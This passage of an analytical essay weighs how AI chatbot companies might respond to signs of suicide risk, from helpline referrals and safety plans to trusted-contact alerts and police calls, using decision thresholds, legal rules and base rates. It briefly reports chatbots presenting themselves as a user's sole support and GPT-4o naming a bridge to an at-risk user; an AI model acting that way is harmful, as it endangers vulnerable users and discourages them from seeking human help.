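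An assistant can only offer a helpline number, and most people who see one don't call. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them have high scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people were already on a suicide prevention website, so someone asking an assistant about a CV may be even less inclined to call.

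*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations, run in September 2026, with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intent to act, declined every recommendation to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

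All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply, but they reacted very differently to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. The researchers tested two versions of five chatbots, and in each case the newer version stopped sooner.

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models seldom repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Unlike OLMo, most of the chatbots readily offered to keep talking. The ones that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. For example, Claude Opus 5 replied "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" when a user turned down crisis lines because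 they would rather keep talking.

Some users will find that comforting, and it may keep them in the conversation, but it may also make calling anyone else seem unnecessary. Courses that teach laypeople to help a suicidal person recommend finding out what is stopping the person from getting help. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about this. The answer could be useful, since a teenager who won't phone because his parents are in the next room might be willing to text.

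Nobody has tested which of these approaches leads more people to seek help. The simulated user refused in the same words every time, and the researchers used the models without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps. The experiment does show that a company can satisfy a law requiring a referral and still leave the outcome almost entirely to the user's first reaction.

An unneeded helpline number is easy to ignore once. If it appears whenever someone mentions being sad, users will learn to skip it, as doctors do with irrelevant drug alerts. It can also sound like a polite way to end the conversation, which is hard on someone who has just mentioned a cousin's death.

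### Helping to make a safety plan

A safety plan is a short personal list to follow when suicidal thoughts get worse. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* describes its usual six parts: the person's warning signs, ways to cope alone, company that takes their mind off suicide, friends or family who can help, professional services, and ways to keep lethal means out of reach.

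The evidence for safety plans is fairly good for adults. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department* cites a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicide attempts and deaths combined. This means that for every 100 people who attempted or died by suicide in a comparison group, 57 did so in a group of the same size who had made a plan. In a letter about this research, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, the psychiatrist Allan House (2022) called the reviewers who produced the estimate "too sanguine." Hospitals often combine a plan with other help, which makes the plan's own effect hard to measure. In a study of American veterans, suicidal behavior fell by about half over six months, but staff had also made follow-up calls, which may explain much of the drop.

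*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) covers short forms of help more broadly, including safety plans, brief therapy, phone calls and postcards, for adults who had attempted suicide. In 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower among those who received the extra help. The researchers had moderate confidence in that result. They found no clear evidence that more of these people went on to see a mental health professional.

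Research on safety planning for teenagers is less encouraging. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to the hospital. The studies were small, with 36 to 250 participants each, so they may have missed a benefit. But a company should not assume that a method tested on adult veterans will protect teenagers.

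A model could go through the six parts with a user in the middle of the night, and the user could save the plan. It would not phone two days later to check in, as the staff in the veterans' study did, unless its company built a way to follow up. Clinicians or trained staff usually provide this kind of help, so the results may not carry over to a plan written with a chatbot.

Offering a safety plan does little harm when the alarm is false, because the plan can't be completed without the user, and a user who isn't suicidal will say so and decline. It is more dangerous to offer a plan to someone who has already taken an overdose, because that person needs an ambulance and discussing warning signs would waste time.

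### Human review

When an assistant asks a question or offers a crisis line number, the user can see it and decline. In human review, a stranger at the company reads the user's conversation. The main benefit of review is that it can stop mistakes before they lead to something worse, such as when a reviewer sees within a minute that the alarming messages are chapters of a novel.

The made-up classifier in the opening example flagged 1,089 users, of whom 90 were in danger and 999 were not. Suppose that reviewers read all the flagged conversations, recognize 81 of the 90 real cases and correctly dismiss 90% of the others. They would pass on about 181 people, of whom 81, or 45%, would be in danger. Without review, relatives or local police would be called about all 1,089 users, of whom only 8% would be in danger. But reviewers would also read the private conversations of 999 people who were not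 in danger, and would wrongly dismiss nine people who needed help.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because they read the same text as the classifier and may be misled by the same messages. They also can't ask the user questions, which is a crisis counselor's best way to find out whether someone is in danger. Review also does little good if the company doesn't act on what its staff find, which British Columbia alleges happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

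### Telling a contact the user has chosen

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose someone the company may alert if they seem to be at risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, who then has a week to accept an invitation explaining the role. If that person declines, the user can ask someone else.

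If OpenAI's automated monitoring finds that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI says it tries to do this in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief email, text message or notification in the app. The message includes the general reason and a request to check in on the user, but no transcript or details of the chat.

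According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review under this feature only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact. This warning gives a user who was only quoting a song a chance to explain. It also lets a suicidal user call the contact before OpenAI notifies them, though the user may instead stop typing.

The message has become more explicit since the launch. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* reported that it originally said the user "may be going through a difficult time," and contacts had to open the details to learn that suicide had come up. The sample on the help page mentions suicide directly. A friend who reads that word is more likely to phone at once, but a false alert will also frighten them more. The sample also says that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation and that the contact isn't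 responsible for keeping the user safe.

Of the responses that involve another person, alerting a contact the user has named probably does the least harm when the alarm is false. The user has agreed to it and chosen who hears, and the likely result is an awkward phone call. It can do more harm if the contact is a partner who now threatens the user, or a friend who gossips.

Its main weakness is that the people who most need it may never sign up. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis. Many did so because they couldn't get professional help or didn't want to burden others. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid worrying a sister is unlikely to give OpenAI the sister's phone number.

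OpenAI also warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. An hour is a long time if someone has already taken an overdose, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. Neither the announcement nor the help page reports how many alerts have been sent, how often reviewers meet the one-hour target, or how often a contact found that nothing was wrong.

### Telling a parent

Trusted Contact developed from an alert for parents. A parent who has linked an account to a teenager's can be notified when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. This sounds like a lower threshold than a serious safety concern about suicide, since a teenager can be acutely distressed about an exam or a breakup.

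There are good reasons to treat minors differently. Parents can lock up medicines, sit with a child overnight and drive to a hospital, and they are usually responsible for the child's care. But a teenager doesn't choose their parents the way an adult chooses a contact. If a boy is distressed because his father hits him, or because he is gay and afraid that his parents will find out, an alert could put him in more danger even if it is correct. A reviewer who has read the conversation may know this, so there is a case for letting reviewers withhold the alert or send help some other way.

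In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations with Claude and displays a banner listing crisis services. Facebook has gone much further since 2017, using software to pick out posts that suggest someone may be suicidal and reviewers who can ask local emergency services to check on the person. Friends usually see a post and might also notice the risk, whereas a private chat may have no reader except the company.

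### Calling emergency services

If someone has taken an overdose and can't or won't call an ambulance, a person who knows about it should call one, because no other response on the list can keep them alive. The case for calling is much weaker when the danger is in the future, because many people in crisis will accept help if somebody asks, as Gould and colleagues found on crisis lines.

In the US, an emergency call about someone's mental health often brings the police. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement to arrests, injuries and shootings, and notes that callers can end up in overcrowded emergency departments with few mental health services. These studies cover crisis calls in general, so they don't show how often a welfare check goes wrong. A check requested by a chatbot company could be riskier than most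 because the officers would know so little about the person. A relative who calls can tell them that the person is deaf or frightened of uniforms, but a company may have only an email address and an approximate location.

The police may take the person to a hospital, where a doctor can detain them. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies what happens next in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. An emergency doctor there can hold someone for up to five days if mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others.

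Simply comparing people who were and weren't detained would be misleading, because doctors detain the patients who seem to be in the most danger. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) instead compares the patients of doctors who detain people at different rates. Doctors near one end of the range hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the other end hospitalized 93%. Patients see whichever doctor is free next, which is largely a matter of chance, so the patients of strict and lenient doctors should be about equally ill. If they fare differently afterwards, the extra hospitalizations are the likely reason.

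This method measures the effect only on patients whom some doctors would detain and others would release, about 43% of those evaluated. For them, hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1%. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime, raising it by 2.6 points from 3.3%.

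Hospitalization also reduced these patients' earnings and made those who had not recently used a homeless shelter more likely to go to one. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in whether patients took their medication or attended outpatient care. One plausible explanation is that several days of detention can make someone lose a job or a home without connecting them to lasting treatment.

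The study does not show that involuntary hospitalization is harmful in general. It can't measure the effect on patients whom every doctor would detain, some of whom may be alive because they were hospitalized. It covers a single county, and hospitals elsewhere may do better. The method also assumes that strict and lenient doctors differ only in how many people they detain. If the lenient doctors also gave better advice to the patients they sent home, the study would overstate the harm caused by hospitalization.

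Even with these limits, the finding matters to a company deciding whether to call the police, especially when the user is like the invented one, who has stated no plan or intent and whom doctors might well disagree about. Because the study compares detention with release after an evaluation, it leaves out the harm of the police visit and the evaluation themselves, which a person who was never in danger would suffer too.

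Emanuel and colleagues cite other research consistent with theirs. A study of people treated for self-harm in California found no clear evidence that hospitalization lowered their risk of suicide. Another found that patients who felt coerced into the hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, although sicker patients may also be more likely to face coercion.

### Whether people will stop confiding

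Users may tell an assistant less if they fear being reported, as Justice Clark predicted of patients, but the evidence so far is only suggestive. Ajmani's respondents had turned to AI partly to avoid stigma. Judd and colleagues note that people who use chatbots for mental health support often value the apparent privacy. Emanuel and colleagues quote a United Nations expert on the right to health, who wrote in 2017 that involuntary treatment had made many people afraid to seek help from mental health services.

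None of this measures how many users would keep quiet if they knew a company might call the police. Ajmani's survey recruited 53 people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, too few to represent users in general. A company could learn more by comparing how often users disclose suicidal thoughts before and after it announces a reporting policy, although a fall could also mean users had moved to another chatbot.

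A user who hides suicidal thoughts to avoid the police will not get the milder responses either, such as a question, a helpline number or a safety plan. A company can reduce this risk by explaining in advance what it will report and to whom, and by asking for consent where it can. If users don't know the rules, some will assume that any mention of suicide brings the police.

### When a company may disclose without consent

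In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from revealing the contents. But a company may give the contents to a government body, such as the police, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

"Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as violence against others. It requires only an honest belief, which protects a company that turns out to be wrong. It permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and a company would need the user's consent or another exception to send the chats to a parent or friend. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem by asking the user beforehand and sharing no chats.

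Since Judge Corley's ruling, it has been unclear whether the act applies to chatbots. If it doesn't, companies must consult their own privacy promises and state law.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is broader in some ways. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, a company may disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of the emergency, such as a relative, a doctor or a police officer. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them in writing without delay, so someone reported by mistake would find out and could complain.

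The Canadian act also lets a company go to the police on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that is about to happen. Like the American exception, this provision does not require the company to report. OpenAI says on its help page that its legal basis for Trusted Contact in Europe is its legitimate interest in protecting users and others. It says it may also rely on "vital interests," a ground in European data protection law for using personal data to protect life, when there is a serious or imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.

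If the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages gave no sign of when or where she might act, OpenAI could have argued there was no emergency yet, and the American exception would have helped little. The Canadian provision on crimes might have helped more, but only if the messages gave reasonable grounds to believe she was about to commit one.

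## How strong the evidence must be before each step

A company that may lawfully call the police still has to decide how sure it should be before calling, just as an assistant must before asking a question. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. They have a formula that compares the harm of acting needlessly with the benefit of acting when the danger is real.

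### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a user is in danger. Let C be the harm a response does to someone who is not in danger, and G the net good it does to someone who is. Acting is better than not acting when the expected good exceeds the expected harm:

p × G > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + G) > C, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (C + G)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C, the harm done by a needless response, to G, the good done by a well-timed one. Someone must judge how many needless responses would be as bad as one missed chance to help, but nobody has to assign a value to a life. If a needless question does a thousandth as much harm as a well-timed one does good, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the ratio is one to ten, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If a response can do as much harm when needless as good when needed,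 the probability of danger must be above 50%. These ratios are assumptions, and people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about them.

Pauker and Kassirer developed this approach for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds, because a doctor can often order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should do neither if the disease is very unlikely, test first if its probability falls between the thresholds, and treat at once if it is very likely. An assistant can test by asking whether the insurance question is about the user. Asking is easy and the answer can change the estimate a great deal, so an assistant should usually ask before doing anything more intrusive. The exception is someone who has already taken an overdose, because they need an ambulance whatever they answer.

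*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula fails when p is the probability of the event that treatment should prevent, because the event then counts twice, in both p and G. For such cases the paper derives a threshold for the risk of the event, equal to the treatment's harm divided by the proportion of events it prevents.

For suicide, the first formula applies to whether the user is in a suicidal crisis now, which is a condition, and the second to whether the user will die within a week, which is an event. Suppose that phoning a user's relative does a ten-thousandth as much harm as a death and saves one in twenty of the people who would otherwise die. The call is then worth making when the risk of death exceeds 0.0001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2%.

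Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients decide how much weight to give a treatment's harms. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, write that a psychiatrist might set a higher threshold for hospital admission if the patient has plenty of support from other people. An assistant often knows little about how a user weighs the harms or how much support they have, though the user may have mentioned being terrified of the police or living alone.

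### The barge with nobody aboard

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, set out a similar comparison for the law of negligence. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose soon afterwards. One of them, the Anna C, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The barge sank with its cargo.

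Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving nobody aboard. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if B is less than P × L. He held that in a crowded wartime harbor it was fair to expect a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

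Precautions rarely remove a risk entirely, so *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* interprets P as the difference a precaution makes to the probability of injury. On that reading, Hand's rule and the doctors' rule are the same. If V is the loss a precaution would prevent when the danger is real, Hand's condition becomes B < p × V. The burden is the same whether or not the danger is real, so C equals B, and the net gain G equals V − B. V therefore equals C + G, and the condition becomes p > C ÷ (C + G).

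The facts also resemble a chatbot case. The employer was at fault because the bargee was not there to notice the damage and call for help, although his absence did not set the Anna C adrift. Hand also counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that the barge must not be his "prison". By the same reasoning, a chatbot company should count its users' loss of privacy when it reads their conversations, as well as the reviewers' wages.

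*Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* argues that courts rarely apply this well-known formula and that it almost never explains their decisions. In its account, courts instead apply standards of care that depend on the parties' rights and relationships. The decisions about pastors and universities support this view, since the courts in those cases first asked what the defendant owed the person who died.

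Juries may not weigh the three quantities as Hand did either. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025) describes five experiments in which 1,046 people read simple injury cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss. According to Private Law Theory's summary, participants judged a defendant more harshly when the burden was smaller than the expected loss. But the probability of harm mattered more to them than the burden of preventing it.

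*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues for comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the greatest burden and the one who faces the greatest expected loss, instead of adding up harms to many people. If a company adds everything up, slight annoyance to a million users might outweigh one life. A paired comparison sets one annoyed novelist against one person who might die, so the question is clearly worth asking. The comparison is much closer for a police visit, because a person wrongly taken to a hospital may also suffer serious harm.

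### What a perfect flag would get right

In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* cites an older count of nearly 800,000 deaths a year, which works out to about 10 in 100,000. At the lower rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week.

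Suppose a company had a perfect flag for suicidal conversations, one that picked out all 1.2 million people and nobody else, and everyone who died that week was among them. If the company treated each flag as a prediction of death within the week, it would be right about 1,400 of the 1.2 million, or 0.12%.

ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion active users in July. In early December, OpenAI put weekly users above 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At that size, 0.15% is 1.8 million people, and the expected number of suicides is about 2,100 a week. The 0.12% stays the same because both numbers grow in proportion to the user base. OpenAI's February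 update included no new estimate of the share of users at risk, so the 0.15% is now more than a year old.

The result depends on some rough assumptions, but none of the following changes to them brings it near 9%. With the American suicide rate of 13.5 per 100,000 in 2020, which *The 9-item Concise Health Risk Tracking* cites, the result rises to 0.17%. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at five times the worldwide rate, it would be about 0.6%. If half of those who died had typed nothing explicit that week, it would fall to 0.06%.

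Better information about the users would not help much. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a model on the health records of people who had just left psychiatric hospital care, a group at far higher risk than ChatGPT's users. Of the 5% with the highest risk scores, 0.19% died by suicide within seven days. The model did identify people at higher risk, since that 5% included 41% of everyone who died in the week, but death within any given week is rare even in this group.

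OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because these messages are so rare, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and specificity would still be wrong about 19 in 20 of the messages it flagged. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

### Matching the response to the flag

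If OpenAI called the police about each of the 1.8 million people, the police would make roughly 860 visits for every death in that week, and they would not prevent all of those deaths. The visits could also cause deaths. Suppose one visit in ten led to the hospitalization of someone whom some doctors would have detained and others released. If the increase in deaths found in Allegheny County applied to these people, each week's 180,000 hospitalizations would cause about 1,800 deaths within three months, nearly as many as the 2,100 the policy was meant to prevent. The county's result may not apply to people whom a chatbot flags, but a policy on this scale could do enormous harm even if the real effect were much smaller.

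The 0.12% is of little help in deciding whether to ask a question. A question is useful to someone who is in a suicidal crisis now, and many people who have written about planning or intent are in one. The threshold for asking applies to the probability of a present crisis, which is presumably far above 0.1% in this group.

Inexpensive help can be worthwhile even if only a tiny share of the people who get it would have died without it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe a study in which Ross and colleagues examined how accurate a suicide flag must be to justify its cost in American primary care. A safety plan with phone calls justified the cost if 0.07% of flagged patients would die by suicide. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, required 0.2%. The perfect flag's 0.12% falls between the two, though ChatGPT's users are not primary care patients and the time periods may differ.

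*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* recommends judging a flag by its net benefit instead of its positive predictive value. Net benefit is the number of real cases flagged minus C/G times the number of false alarms. The made-up classifier in the opening example flagged 90 people in danger and 999 who were not. If C/G is 1/1000 for a response, the net benefit is about 90 − 1 = 89. If C/G is 1/10, it is about 90 − 100 = −10, so acting on every flag would do more harm than good.

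Human review can change that result. In the earlier calculation, reviewers forwarded 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as a tenth of a real case, the net benefit of acting is 81 − 10, or 71. The company would still have to subtract the harm of reading 999 private conversations for nothing.

Because of the false alarms, *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) makes the more radical argument that mental health services should stop using risk to decide whom to help and try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. NICE later made the first of these recommendations too.

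An assistant can follow this advice for some things, such as warning everyone about a deadly drug combination or omitting from every answer any details that would help a person die. But it can't sensibly ask everyone about suicide. Taken literally, a 0.1% threshold might require that, since 0.15% of users show explicit signs in a week. Because those signs are explicit, the assistant can identify these users without questioning the rest. C and G also change with repetition, because a question asked every Monday becomes more annoying and less useful.

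OpenAI already requires more evidence for more serious steps when someone may be planning violence. A reviewer can dismiss a flag or send it for more detailed review, and cases that may involve serious harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company tells the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, though it says the user need not have stated a target, means or time. OpenAI attaches no probabilities to these steps, so outsiders can't tell how much harm from false alarms it would accept to prevent one attack.

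### Applying the thresholds to the invented user

The five messages and some made-up numbers can show how the thresholds work. Suppose a user who has shown no sign of danger has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in a suicidal crisis. Each message then raises the odds according to how much more common it is among people in a crisis than among everyone else.

| Message | How many times as common in a crisis | Probability of a crisis afterwards |
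|---|---|---|
| Day 1: help with a CV after losing a job | 3 | 0.15% |
| Day 6: a schedule, and hardly sleeping | 2 | 0.3% |
| Day 13: a new home for the dog | 2 | 0.6% |
| Day 19: life insurance and suicide | 20 | 11% |
| Day 21: thanks and goodbye | 2 | 19% |

Suppose also that the ratio of harm to benefit is 1 to 1,000 for asking how the user is coping, 1 to 100 for asking directly about suicide, 1 to 10 for alerting a chosen contact, and 1 to 1 for calling the police. The thresholds are then about 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50%, respectively.

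On these numbers, the assistant should ask from day 1 how the user is coping, which a tactful person would probably do anyway. On day 19, it should ask about suicide. Alerting a contact also becomes barely worthwhile that day, but the assistant should ask first because the answer could show whether an alert is needed. If the user says a cousin has died and left a policy, and people in a crisis give such an answer a tenth as often as others, the probability falls to about 1%. If the user says yes, the assistant no longer has to guess. On day 21, the probability is still far below the threshold for calling the police.

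The multipliers for the job, the sleep and the dog are low because money trouble could explain all three, and multiplying higher ones as if they were independent would exaggerate the danger. If the insurance question were only ten times as common in a crisis as otherwise, the probability on day 19 would be about 6%, too low for alerting a contact. Asking about suicide would still be justified if the ratio were only about 1.7, and it is hard to believe that it is lower than that.

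### Five standards for "ought to have known"

The thresholds help decide what to do with a given probability, but the law also needs a standard for who should have noticed the danger, and from what information. A court or legislature could choose from at least five standards: actual knowledge, what an attentive friend would have understood, what a trained professional would have understood, the model's own assessment when given the transcript to review, or what all the information in the company's systems would have shown.

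The table applies each standard to the example. Nobody has run the model's review, so those entries are guesses.

| Message | Actual knowledge only | Attentive friend | Trained professional | Model reviewing the transcript so far | Everything the systems hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: CV | A lost job | Sympathizes | Notes a recent loss | Probably no concern | Adds earlier chats |
| Day 6: schedule | Poor sleep | Asks what is wrong | Asks about mood too | Probably stress | Adds log-in times |
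| Day 13: dog | A dog needs a home | Asks why | Asks why, and how the user feels | Perhaps slight concern | Adds any talk of moving |
| Day 19: insurance | A question mentioning suicide | Asks if the user is all right | Asks directly about suicide | Probably concern | Adds a classifier's score |
| Day 21: goodbye | A goodbye | Phones the user | Checks on safety that day | Probably more concern | Adds a canceled subscription |

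Under a standard of actual knowledge, the company would not be expected to know that this user was in danger, because the user never said so. Even a reviewer who read all five messages would know only what the user had written. The standard would still cover the Raines' case if their allegations are true, since their son repeatedly stated the danger.

The attentive friend standard is close to the Restatement's "reason to know". A friend who remembers the dog would find the insurance question alarming. Common sense also helps more in medical cases than one might expect. People at Scott Winters's church rightly thought he should go to the hospital. But few friends would know that hiccups after a mixture of sedatives can be a sign that breathing is failing.

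A trained professional would know that, and would also ask about suicide more readily. Professionals are poor at predicting who will die, so the standard can fairly require them to ask and respond well, but not to foresee a death. The standard also fits a general-purpose assistant awkwardly on day 6, because someone who wants a weekly schedule may find questions about mood intrusive, while a therapist's patient expects them. It fits much better for drug interactions and chest pain, because the user has asked a medical question.

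The model's own review is the most novel of the five. An investigator could give the model the five messages and ask whether the user might be in danger. If its answer was yes, but it had originally replied to the same messages as if nothing were wrong, the company could hardly argue that its technology was unable to detect the danger. The failure would lie in how the company had designed or trained the assistant to use inferences it could already make.

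However, the request to review is itself a hint, like the instruction that may have improved the results in the study by Liu and colleagues. A model that reports danger in every transcript would also make its company appear at fault after every death, so the test has to include harmless transcripts and count the false alarms. And if each company were responsible only for what its own model concluded, the company with the worst model would have the lightest duty. A court could avoid this by using the best model the company was running at the time.

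Routine review of this kind also seems to place only a small burden, in Hand's sense, on ordinary users. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with them and those written without them, though the test didn't measure the loss of privacy.

The broadest option is to count everything in the company's systems as evidence. OpenAI's monitoring draws on what users write and how they behave, and its reviewers may look at patterns over time. The invented user's log-in times might show whether their bad sleep was new. A canceled subscription on day 21 could explain the goodbye, or it could be another step in putting their affairs in order.

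By day 19, the friend, the professional and probably the model would all have enough reason to ask the user about their safety. They differ mainly over days 6 and 13, when the choice is whether to ask a kind question. None of the standards would support calling the police based on these messages alone.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think they could have predicted an outcome once they know it. Someone who reads the five messages after a death will find the notice about the dog more ominous than it was on day 13. The *Tarasoff* majority said that hindsight alone is not enough to prove negligence, but jurors can't forget the outcome when they decide a case.

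Juries also see an unusual sample of conversations. In a week when 1.8 million users show explicit signs, about 2,100 of ChatGPT's users might die by suicide, and only a few of their families will sue. Jurors don't see the similar messages written by people who are still alive. Knowing about the death makes the harm look more probable, and probability was the part of Hand's formula that most influenced the experiment's participants, so the bias could distort a verdict even if jurors weighed everything else fairly.

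The invented example has the same flaw, because somebody deliberately chose the five messages. Bowen Wan sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week. A user who wrote that much would send about 4,500 in three weeks, and the five would be scattered among messages about recipes, work and football.

A standard of actual knowledge is the least vulnerable to hindsight because it depends only on whether the user stated the danger. A standard that counts everything in the company's systems is the most vulnerable, because the more a company stores, the more likely something in it will look like a warning afterwards. Standards based on what a friend or a professional would have inferred fall in between. Hindsight can affect the professional standard because an expert witness who testifies about what a competent psychiatrist would have asked usually knows that the user died.

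A model's review has an advantage here because an investigator can hide the outcome from the model. The model can read the messages up to day 13, then up to day 19, mixed with transcripts from users who came to no harm. The investigator can repeat the test a thousand times and report how often the model flagged a concern. The test has to use the model version from the time of the conversations, since a newer one may have learned about the death from news reports in its training data. A panel of clinicians could do a similar blind test more slowly, and perhaps should, in case the model misses things that people would notice.

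### Privacy

An assistant has to process a message to answer it, so users lose no additional privacy if it is also expected to notice danger in the current conversation. The same is largely true of earlier conversations if the user has turned on memory. Holding the assistant to a friend's standard in these cases only requires it to make better use of information it already has.

A separate review of every transcript is more intrusive, even if only software does it, because its purpose is to judge the user. Limits on how long the company keeps the results and who may see them reduce the harm. Making a company responsible for everything in its systems would push it to connect billing records, log-in times and old conversations for everyone, including the great majority who are in no danger. Lior warns that the resulting surveillance might in some situations violate the Fourth Amendment, which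 protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

Lior predicts that under the narrower duty she proposes, companies would protect privacy by giving staff access only to flagged conversations. That would be good for most users, but nobody at the company could then discover what the classifier had missed.

### The incentive not to look

A company that is liable only for what it knows can reduce its liability by knowing less. Lior warns that too broad a duty could also lead companies to stop monitoring. In a shorter article, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. This would protect companies from liability for unread flags, but it would also reward a company for employing no reviewers. Google might then owe Jonathan Gavalas's father nothing for 38 flags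 if nobody had read them.

Willful blindness would be hard to prove, because a company can say it stopped monitoring to protect users' privacy, and it may be telling the truth.

Under *Carroll Towing*, a court could avoid the question of motive. Not knowing that the Anna C was leaking did not excuse her owner, because keeping someone aboard in working hours was a reasonable precaution. A court could likewise ask how much money and loss of privacy checking users' conversations would have involved, and how much harm it would probably have prevented. Reading one conversation from each of 1.8 million users, at five minutes each, would take about 4,300 full-time reviewers. That is a heavy burden, but a company could reduce it by having software sort the conversations first and giving reviewers only the most serious.

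Some laws already limit what a company can gain by not checking whether users are in danger. A company can't comply with New York's law on AI companions if it switches detection off, and not knowing about a user's danger doesn't by itself defeat a claim that the product's design was defective.

It is also harder to withhold messages from the model than from the staff, because the model has to process a message to answer it. A standard based on the information available to the model would therefore still apply if a company dismissed every reviewer. The company could still evade the standard by removing the assistant's memory, but it would lose a feature that many users like. On day 21 the model would then have only a thank-you and a goodbye to process, and a court would have to decide whether selling an assistant without memory was itself careless.

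## How models are trained to make the judgement

Whether an assistant asks about suicide on day 19 depends largely on decisions its company made months earlier. The company writes down how the model should behave and trains it to do so. It usually also runs separate software to catch what the model misses.

### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to respond supportively and put safety first when "context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's safety or life" (OpenAI, 2025). This applies even if the user has not stated any intent, so the model has to infer danger from implicit cues. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

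OpenAI's example of "strongly suggests" is a single message, which sets a lower bar than the phrase implies. The user has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy something that could be a means of suicide. A good reply expresses concern and offers crisis support, while a bad one sympathizes and then answers the question, as GPT-4o did when it named a bridge. By that standard, the insurance question on day 19 probably qualifies if the model also has the information about the job and the dog, but the earlier messages almost certainly don't.

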